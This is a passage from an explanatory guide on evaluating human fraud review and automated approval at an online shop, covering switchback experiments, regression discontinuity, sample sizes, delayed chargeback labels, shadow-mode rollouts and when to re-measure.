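Banks may also refuse more of the shop's payments if fraud rises. Microsoft found that when its chargeback rate rose by one percentage point, banks' acceptance of its payments fell by about 15 points. Suppose the shop takes 250,000 orders a quarter, all of about $200. The 80 extra frauds in the trial would raise its fraud rate by 0.03 points. If the relationship Microsoft found also held for the shop, banks would refuse about 1,200 more orders, at a cost of up to $72,000, which is more than three times the $20,800 that automatic approval saved. The relationship is a correlation at one very large merchant, and other causes could explain part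 of it. The trial can't detect this cost because banks would refuse payments from both groups, so the shop should watch its acceptance rate closely after it stops reviewing a range.

### Alternating between policies

To include congestion, the shop can run a switchback experiment, in which all orders in a given period get the same policy and a random draw picks the policy for each period. The idea comes from farming, and *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) cites a 1941 study that alternated the diets of dairy cows. Ride-hailing and delivery companies now use switchback experiments because a change for some drivers affects all the others.

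The main difficulty is carryover. If a heavy review day leaves a backlog, the next day starts badly whatever its policy. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) works out when to switch policies if carryover lasts for a known time. Switching more often gives more independent comparisons but leaves fewer periods free of carryover. The paper's design minimises the worst-case error by choosing the policy with a fair coin toss about once per carryover period and making the first and last blocks twice as long as the others.

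Suppose the shop compares reviewing all orders above 2% with reviewing only those above 5%, and a backlog never lasts more than a day. In a 28-day experiment, the shop tosses a coin on day 1 to choose the policy for the first two days, then tosses again each day from day 3 to day 27, with the last toss also covering day 28. The analysis uses a day's costs only if the day before had the same policy, which leaves about half the days. To see whether the difference in costs could be due to chance, the shop can simulate the full set of coin tosses thousands of times, keeping the daily costs as they were, and count how often the difference is at least as large as the one it observed.

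A shop that ignores carryover needs a much longer experiment. Under the assumptions of *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, the error of a standard switchback shrinks no faster than one over the cube root of the number of periods, so halving it takes at least eight times as many periods. Without carryover, it would take four times as many. Discarding the data from just after each switch helps considerably. A shop that switches every Monday, for instance, could leave out Monday's data.

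Assigning policies by a fair coin flip can also give one policy most of the Saturdays. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (Xiong and Chin, 2024) shows that balancing such regular patterns between the policies makes the estimate more precise. Xiong and Chin also recommend random start and end times, which reduce the influence of other experiments running at the same time. Using data from a ride-sharing platform, they produced a design with a mean squared error 33% lower than the platform's existing design. Their method relies on past data. The coin-flip method of Bojinov and colleagues assumes very little about how outcomes behave, so it is safer for a shop without good records. A later paper, *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026), studies how to choose the lengths of the periods when they are random.

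In a fraud switchback, which alternates between lenient and strict review by day, each chargeback must count against the day of the order, not the day it arrives. Lenient days can also affect strict ones, because thieves who discover that a trick works will try it again on a strict day. The design can't deal with this carryover if it lasts for months.

An operator can sometimes keep assigning individual orders and correct for the queue mathematically. Li, Johari and colleagues (2023), in *Experimenting Under Stochastic Congestion*, model customers who see a price and a queue and decide whether to join. Each customer randomly gets a slightly higher or lower price. The price directly affects whether that customer joins, and each customer who joins makes the queue longer for later ones. The researchers use the queue model to calculate the total effect from the direct effects and the time the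 queue spends at each length. Within the model, their best estimates are at least as accurate as the standard analysis of a switchback, and the operator doesn't have to choose a period length in advance.

A fraud team could raise or lower the review threshold slightly for each order in the same way. But the queueing model has a single server and customers who choose whether to wait, whereas software decides which orders join a fraud queue. The team would have to adapt the method and check it against a switchback experiment before relying on it.

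### When the shop can't randomise

If a bank or regulator rules out random approval, the shop can compare orders just below its review threshold with orders just above it, which economists call a regression discontinuity design. If the threshold is 5%, orders scoring 4.9% and 5.1% should be almost equally risky, so a sudden change in cost at 5% is probably due to review. The result applies only near the threshold, but that is the range that matters when the shop decides whether to move it.

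The comparison fails if something else changes at the same score, such as a request for a phone code, or if thieves or staff can move orders across the threshold. It is also more complicated when the shop reviews some orders below the threshold. At the merchant that Amarasinghe and colleagues studied, reviewed orders from outside the usual score range made up 6.2% of the dataset.

The shop can allow for such rules if they work the same way on both sides of the line. Suppose analysts review 10% of the orders scored just below 5% and 95% of those scored just above it, and missed fraud falls from 48 to 31 per 1,000 orders. The extra 850 reviews per 1,000 orders stopped 17 frauds, so reviewing every order would stop about 20. At $200 per fraud, that saves $4,000, the same as the cost of 1,000 reviews, so review at this score loses money once the shop counts delay and false declines.

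An operator can also compare strict and lenient analysts to estimate how a decline affects later business, using the same groups that earlier showed whether the extra declines were worthwhile. If each order goes to whoever is free next, the two groups should receive similar orders. Suppose the strict analysts wrongly decline an extra 7% of all their orders, and the shop later earns $1.20 less per customer they reviewed than per customer the lenient analysts reviewed. Each extra false decline then costs about $17 in later profit ($1.20 / 0.07).

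This comparison works only if analysts can't pick their own orders or pass difficult ones to a particular colleague. Analysts must also affect later purchases only through their decisions. If a strict analyst is also slow or rude on the phone, that would bias the estimate. And a strict analyst should decline every order that a lenient one would. The $17 applies only to customers whose orders some analysts would approve and others would decline. Because analysts reviewed every order, the shop also can't use the comparison to decide whether to review orders at all.

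Before-and-after figures are the weakest evidence. Between 2016 and 2018, Microsoft cut its reviews from 550,000 to 240,000 while its fraud losses and false-positive rate also fell. This is a 56% reduction, although the Microsoft paper also gives it as 70%, perhaps because the business was growing. Microsoft also introduced new models and a new decision system during that time, so the figures suggest it could manage with fewer reviews but don't measure how much each review had been saving.

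## How much evidence is enough, and when does it expire?

A shop has enough evidence about its reviewers when more evidence would not change what it does. A test with 75 known frauds can be enough to reject a 2% review threshold, but choosing between 5% and 6% may take thousands of reviewed orders. Most fraud reports take weeks or months to arrive, so the results are already old when the shop first reads them. A new model or a smaller review team can make them obsolete at once.

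### How many cases a detection rate needs

Malhotra and Indrayan (2010), in *A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity*, use a standard formula for medical tests that also works for reviewers:

cases needed = 1.96² × rate × (1 − rate) / (margin² × prevalence).

The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. Estimating a 70% detection rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 323 known frauds. If 5% of the queue is fraudulent, analysts have to review about 6,500 orders to see that many. The same reviews include about 6,100 honest orders, enough to estimate a 5% false-decline rate to within about half a percentage point.

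Halving the margin quadruples the sample, so a margin of 2.5 points requires about 25,800 cases. *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* (Bujang, 2023) uses a more exact method and gets 26,580. Bujang advises medical researchers against recruiting that many people merely to show that a test has a sensitivity of 70%.

These numbers apply only if the shop knows which orders were fraudulent, including the ones its analysts declined. In the earlier random-release example, the queue contained about 510 frauds, but the shop had released only 90 declined orders, so the detection rate could be from 58% to 77%. Releasing about 265 would have narrowed the range to 65–75%, at a cost of roughly $4,800.

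The shop needs a sample this large for each group it wants to measure. Estimating ten analysts individually with this precision would take 323 frauds per analyst, or about 65,000 reviews in total.

### From error rates to a range for the threshold

Suppose the 6,500 reviews show a detection rate of 70% and a false-decline rate of 5%. The corrected rule then gives a break-even probability of 5.2% for the $200 headphones. To see how much sampling error could change this result, the shop can draw both rates at random from their likely ranges a few thousand times and recalculate the break-even probability each time. About 95% of the results would fall between 4.8% and 5.7%.

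With only 75 known frauds, uncertainty about the detection rate alone would give a range of 4.6% to 6.1%. The whole range is still well above 2%, so the shop could raise its threshold without waiting for the larger test.

Beyond 6,500 reviews, uncertainty about the cost of a false decline matters more than sampling error. Raising that cost from $18 to $96, the range tried earlier, moves the break-even probability from 3.8% to 6.4%. The shop would learn more by tracking what declined customers buy later than by reviewing another 20,000 orders.

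Small errors in the threshold also cost little. If the threshold is half a percentage point away from the true break-even probability, the shop loses at most about 72 cents on each order it mishandles as a result.

### How many orders a cost trial needs

A trial that compares the cost of review with the cost of automatic approval has to allow for costs that vary widely, since most approved orders cost nothing and a few cost $200. If 5% are fraudulent, the standard deviation is 200 × √(0.05 × 0.95), or about $44. The number of orders needed in each group is

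2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × standard deviation² / difference².

To detect a difference of $3 an order, the trial requires about 3,300 orders in each group. The 0.84 gives it 80% power, so a real $3 difference would produce a statistically significant result in four trials out of five. Raising the power to 90% requires about 4,400 orders per group. Detecting a $1 difference at 80% power requires about 30,000. These figures are slightly higher than necessary because costs vary less among reviewed orders.

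Rare large losses sharply increase the number of orders a trial needs. If one order in 100 is for $5,000 instead of $200, the average order rises only to $248, but the standard deviation of the cost per order rises to about $120, and the trial needs 25,000 orders per group. An automatically approved group of 3,300 would contain one or two large frauds on average, each adding about $1.50 to the average cost per order, but about one such group in five would contain none.

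Companies that run experiments on customer spending have the same difficulty. *Variance Reduction for Heavy-Tailed Monetization Metrics in Ranking Experiments via Post-Stratification* (2026) reports that the top 0.01% of users dominated the variance in one such measure. When both groups received the same treatment, the usual test found a false difference in 2% to 4% of trials instead of the intended 5%. A test that is too strict also misses more real differences, and the paper warns that more traffic or time may not fix this. *Beyond Normality* (2025) calculates that a reliable t-test needs hundreds of millions of observations for some extremely skewed measures, such as a streamer's number of fans.

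In the $5,000 example, comparing large and small orders separately and then combining the results would reduce the required sample by only about 4%, because most of the variation comes from which few large orders turn out to be fraudulent. The shop could instead run the trial on ordinary orders and decide about large ones from the analysts' error rates, but it would then need separate evidence on how well the analysts judge large orders.

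### How long fraud labels take to arrive

*TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the payments company Ant International, measures how quickly the company received fraud chargebacks and fraud reports from banks for payments made in April and May 2026. Delays in receiving this information can make review look much worse than it is.

The last column below applies them to an invented trial of $200 orders, of which 10% are fraudulent. Analysts catch 70% of the fraud and wrongly decline 5% of honest orders, so the true saving from review is $6.85 an order compared with automatic approval.

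| Follow-up for every order | Fraud labels received | Apparent saving from review |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 65.5% | $0.57 |
| 60 days | 85.7% | $4.25 |
| 90 days | 93.9% | $5.74 |
| 120 days | 98.3% | $6.54 |

The shop pays for reviews immediately, but it learns what they prevented only as chargebacks arrive in the automatically approved group, so at 30 days review seems barely worthwhile. The percentages slightly understate the delays because they exclude labels that had not arrived when the researchers extracted the data, about five to seven months after the payments.

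A shop could correct an early count by dividing it by the share of labels that usually arrive in that time, but the result will be wrong if that share changes. Within 30 days, 67.2% of the April labels had arrived, compared with 64.1% of the May labels. Using April's share to estimate May's total would give a figure about 5% too low, and the error could be much larger for a new type of fraud. Prati and de Faria's method, which fills in missing outcomes with the model's probabilities, recovered the detection rate on some real datasets but only partly corrected other measures.

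Judging the trial is safer once every order has had the same follow-up time. Solozobov (2026) says in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* that payment systems commonly wait 120 days or more when evaluating fraud models. Early results can also make correct alerts look mistaken. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes an attack in which the platform banned many flagged accounts only in later fraud cases, so an early check would have counted them as false alarms.

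Victims of instant-payment fraud may report it sooner. In their simulation of Brazil's Pix system, Zeimarani and colleagues assumed that 35% of reports had a median delay of 20 minutes and the rest a median of five days. They based these delays on central bank statistics.

### Why monitoring can't replace new outcomes

Operators can watch for changes in scores or customer data while they wait for labels, but these checks miss some of the most harmful changes. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) tested four such monitors on 1.37 million loans. They responded when the applicants' data changed, but showed no change at all when only the outcomes changed, because none of them used outcomes. In fraud, the equivalent is a thief who learns to make his orders look exactly like honest ones.

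*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, published by Jie Deng in August 2026, proposes a way to make decisions despite this gap. It works in four steps:

1. The firm sets a limit, such as 2% fraud among automatically approved payments, and audits a random share of payments.

2. For each possible approval threshold, it counts the frauds in audits whose results have arrived. It then calculates the highest fraud rate that is reasonably consistent with that count.

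3. It adds an allowance for ageing evidence, which is the average age of the audits multiplied by the fastest rise in fraud that the firm is willing to assume.

4. If the total is within the limit, software may approve payments below that threshold. Otherwise people keep reviewing them.

On one simulated day, the firm had 6,643 usable audits with an average age of 15 days, and 85 of them had found fraud. The upper estimate of the fraud rate was 1.906%, so the threshold passed when the firm made no allowance for the audits' age. It would have failed if the firm had assumed that the fraud rate could rise by more than about 0.006 percentage points a day. Software approved 2,777 of that day's 3,267 payments, and 41 of those, or 1.5%, were fraudulent.

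The firm has to choose the allowance because it can't be calculated from the data. Deng proves this by imagining two worlds with identical records up to today. In one, none of the payments that software is now approving are fraudulent, and in the other, all of them are. The firm would make the same decision in both because it doesn't yet know the outcomes of those payments. It therefore can't guarantee from its records alone that current risk is below the limit. It also needs an assumption about how fast risk can change.

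The results depend heavily on that assumption. In the next table, a 1% allowance means the fraud rate may rise by 1% of the firm's limit in each period.

| Allowance per period | Online payments (days) | European card payments (hours) | Bitcoin transactions (time steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.4% automated | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| 1% | 53.0% | 40.5% | 73.8% |
| 2.5% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 59.5% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

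The periods and risk limits differ, so readers can't rank the datasets by comparing columns. The high figures in the top row depend on the assumption that old evidence is as good as new. Even under that assumption, the share of European card payments automated ranged from about 33% to 96%, depending on which payments the simulation happened to audit.

Setting the allowance too low can make the method much more likely to authorise automation wrongly. In a separate stress test, it did so in at most about 4% of trials with the correct allowance, but in as much as 61% with half that allowance. Too large an allowance was safe, but it blocked nearly all the automation that would have been acceptable.

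Deng simulated both the audits and the label delays, and the datasets contain no analysts' decisions. Analysts' errors enter only the cost formula, as a single detection rate, and don't affect the test for automation. The simulated audits are always right because they return the dataset's label. If human auditors who catch 70% of fraud had found those 85 cases, the upper estimate would be about 2.7%, and the threshold would fail. If they also wrongly flagged 5% of honest payments, they would report more than 300 extra frauds. A firm should therefore base the test on later evidence, such as chargebacks, instead of the auditors' verdicts.

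The framework also sends payments for human review whenever the evidence for automation is too weak, without checking whether reviewers would do better. Suppose the 2,777 payments were all $200 orders, and the analysts caught 70% of fraud and wrongly declined 5% of honest orders. At a fraud rate of 1.5%, review would cost the shop about $5.40 more per order than approval, or about $15,000 for the day.

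### Starting in shadow mode

A shop can introduce a new review policy first in shadow mode, then on a small share of live orders, and then on a gradually larger share. In shadow mode, software records what the new policy would have decided while the old policy remains in effect. This shows whether the data arrive on time, how many orders would go to review, and whether the scores are calibrated on orders with known outcomes.

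Hospitals call this a silent trial. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in infants. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks an affected infant above an unaffected one, fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than guessing. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format differed from those in development. After they corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91.

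Ant International's test of its new fraud model on small merchants' payments began in a similar way. From June 8 to August 2, 2026, the company scored the payments without intervening. The 0.5% of payments that the new model scored highest contained 30% of the fraud, compared with 7% for the old model. The models then made live decisions until October 14. The new model reduced the chargeback rate by 28%, with a likely range of 11% to 42%. Han and colleagues had only 11 to 83 days of follow-up for those payments and report no figures for human reviewers.

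Shadow mode can't show how reviewers will perform under a new policy, because they are still working through the old queue. In the earlier example, raising the threshold from 2% to 5.2% cut the queue from 1,000 orders to 400 and raised the share that were fraudulent from 5% to about 7%. The shop can look up how its analysts judged those 400 orders, but they were also reviewing 600 others at the time and had a different idea of how common fraud was. If the new policy widens the review band, there may be no human decisions on the added orders.

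*Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018) reports that Microsoft's review teams rejected more orders when recently reported fraud increased and let more fraud through when it fell. The teams also found fraud harder to detect when the system sent them fewer fraudulent orders. The paper doesn't quantify these effects, but it describes actual fraud review rather than a laboratory experiment.

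Shadow mode also can't reveal automation bias. A hospital test described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* hid the AI's output from radiologists. This protected patients, but it also meant the test couldn't show whether the output would mislead radiologists. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* likewise says that learning whether an output changes clinicians' behaviour requires a study in which they see it.

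### Moving to live orders

In the second stage, a few analysts should work entirely under the new policy, because mixing a few new-policy orders into everyone's queue wouldn't expose any analyst to the new workload or fraud rate. If 7% of reviewed orders are fraudulent, the analysts would need to review about 4,500 orders to see 323 frauds. Three analysts who each review 15 orders an hour for seven hours a day would need about three weeks. Labels would take another 90 days, so the shop could judge the results about four months after the start. It would still need random release or seeded cases to learn about the orders analysts decline.

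The shop should write down the conditions for stopping before the first live order. These limits are examples:

| Stage | Expand when | Stop when |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Scores are calibrated, and the predicted queue fits the team's capacity | More than 1% of orders lack data that the model needs |
| 10% of orders | The likely range for net saving is above zero after 90 days of follow-up | Reported fraud losses reach their limit, or the average wait exceeds 30 minutes for three days |
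| 50% of orders, then all | Error rates and waits stay within the ranges from the previous stage | Any earlier limit is broken |

A loss limit has to allow for fraud labels that arrive late. If the shop wants to lose no more than $10,000 to fraud on a batch of orders, it should act when reported losses reach about $6,500 after 30 days, since about a third of the labels are still to come. For newer orders, the trigger should be even lower.

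The shop can check limits on losses and waiting times every day, but it shouldn't keep testing whether the new policy is better and stop at the first significant result. Ten equally spaced tests at the usual 5% level raise the chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist to about 19%. The shop can instead choose one date for the decision or use a method designed for repeated checks, such as the confidence sequences Solozobov describes.

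### When to measure again

Some changes should prompt a new measurement even if the last one is recent.

| Event | What may have changed | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Calibration and the mix of cases in the queue | Calibration, and both error rates by score range |
| New threshold | Workload and the share of fraud | Both error rates near the threshold, and waiting times |
| New fraud pattern | How easily analysts recognise fraud, and how soon victims report it | Detection rate for that pattern, and label delay |
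| Fewer or newer staff | Average skill and the time available per order | Error rates by analyst, and the cost of one more review |
| New review tool | Which facts analysts read and how far they rely on advice | Error rates and review time with and without the tool |

Overall accuracy changes with the prevalence of fraud, as it did in the Feedzai experiments, so a fall in accuracy doesn't prove that reviewers have got worse. Prati and de Faria recommend watching measures that don't depend directly on prevalence. In fraud review, these are the detection rate and the false-decline rate.

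Seeded cases give the quickest warning because their outcomes are already known. About 44 seeded frauds give an 80% chance of noticing a drop in the detection rate from 70% to 50%. Noticing a drop to 60% takes about 170 for the same chance.

Solozobov suggests several responses to a warning, from more manual review to a return to the previous system. If the warning is about the reviewers, sending them more orders could increase losses.

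Even without any of these events, a measurement needs an expiry date. The shop can set one by adapting Deng's allowance for ageing evidence. Suppose it reviews headphones orders with a fraud probability of 7% or more. At 7%, review pays for itself if analysts catch at least 52% of the fraud. The latest test puts the detection rate at 65% or higher, which leaves a margin of 13 points. If the shop assumes that the rate could fall by up to two points a month, the evidence lasts about six and a half months from the date of the reviews. The labels take three of those months to arrive, so the shop should start its next test almost as soon as it has the results of the last one. The figure of two points a month is invented, and the shop should replace it with the largest fall it sees between its own repeated tests, plus a safety margin.
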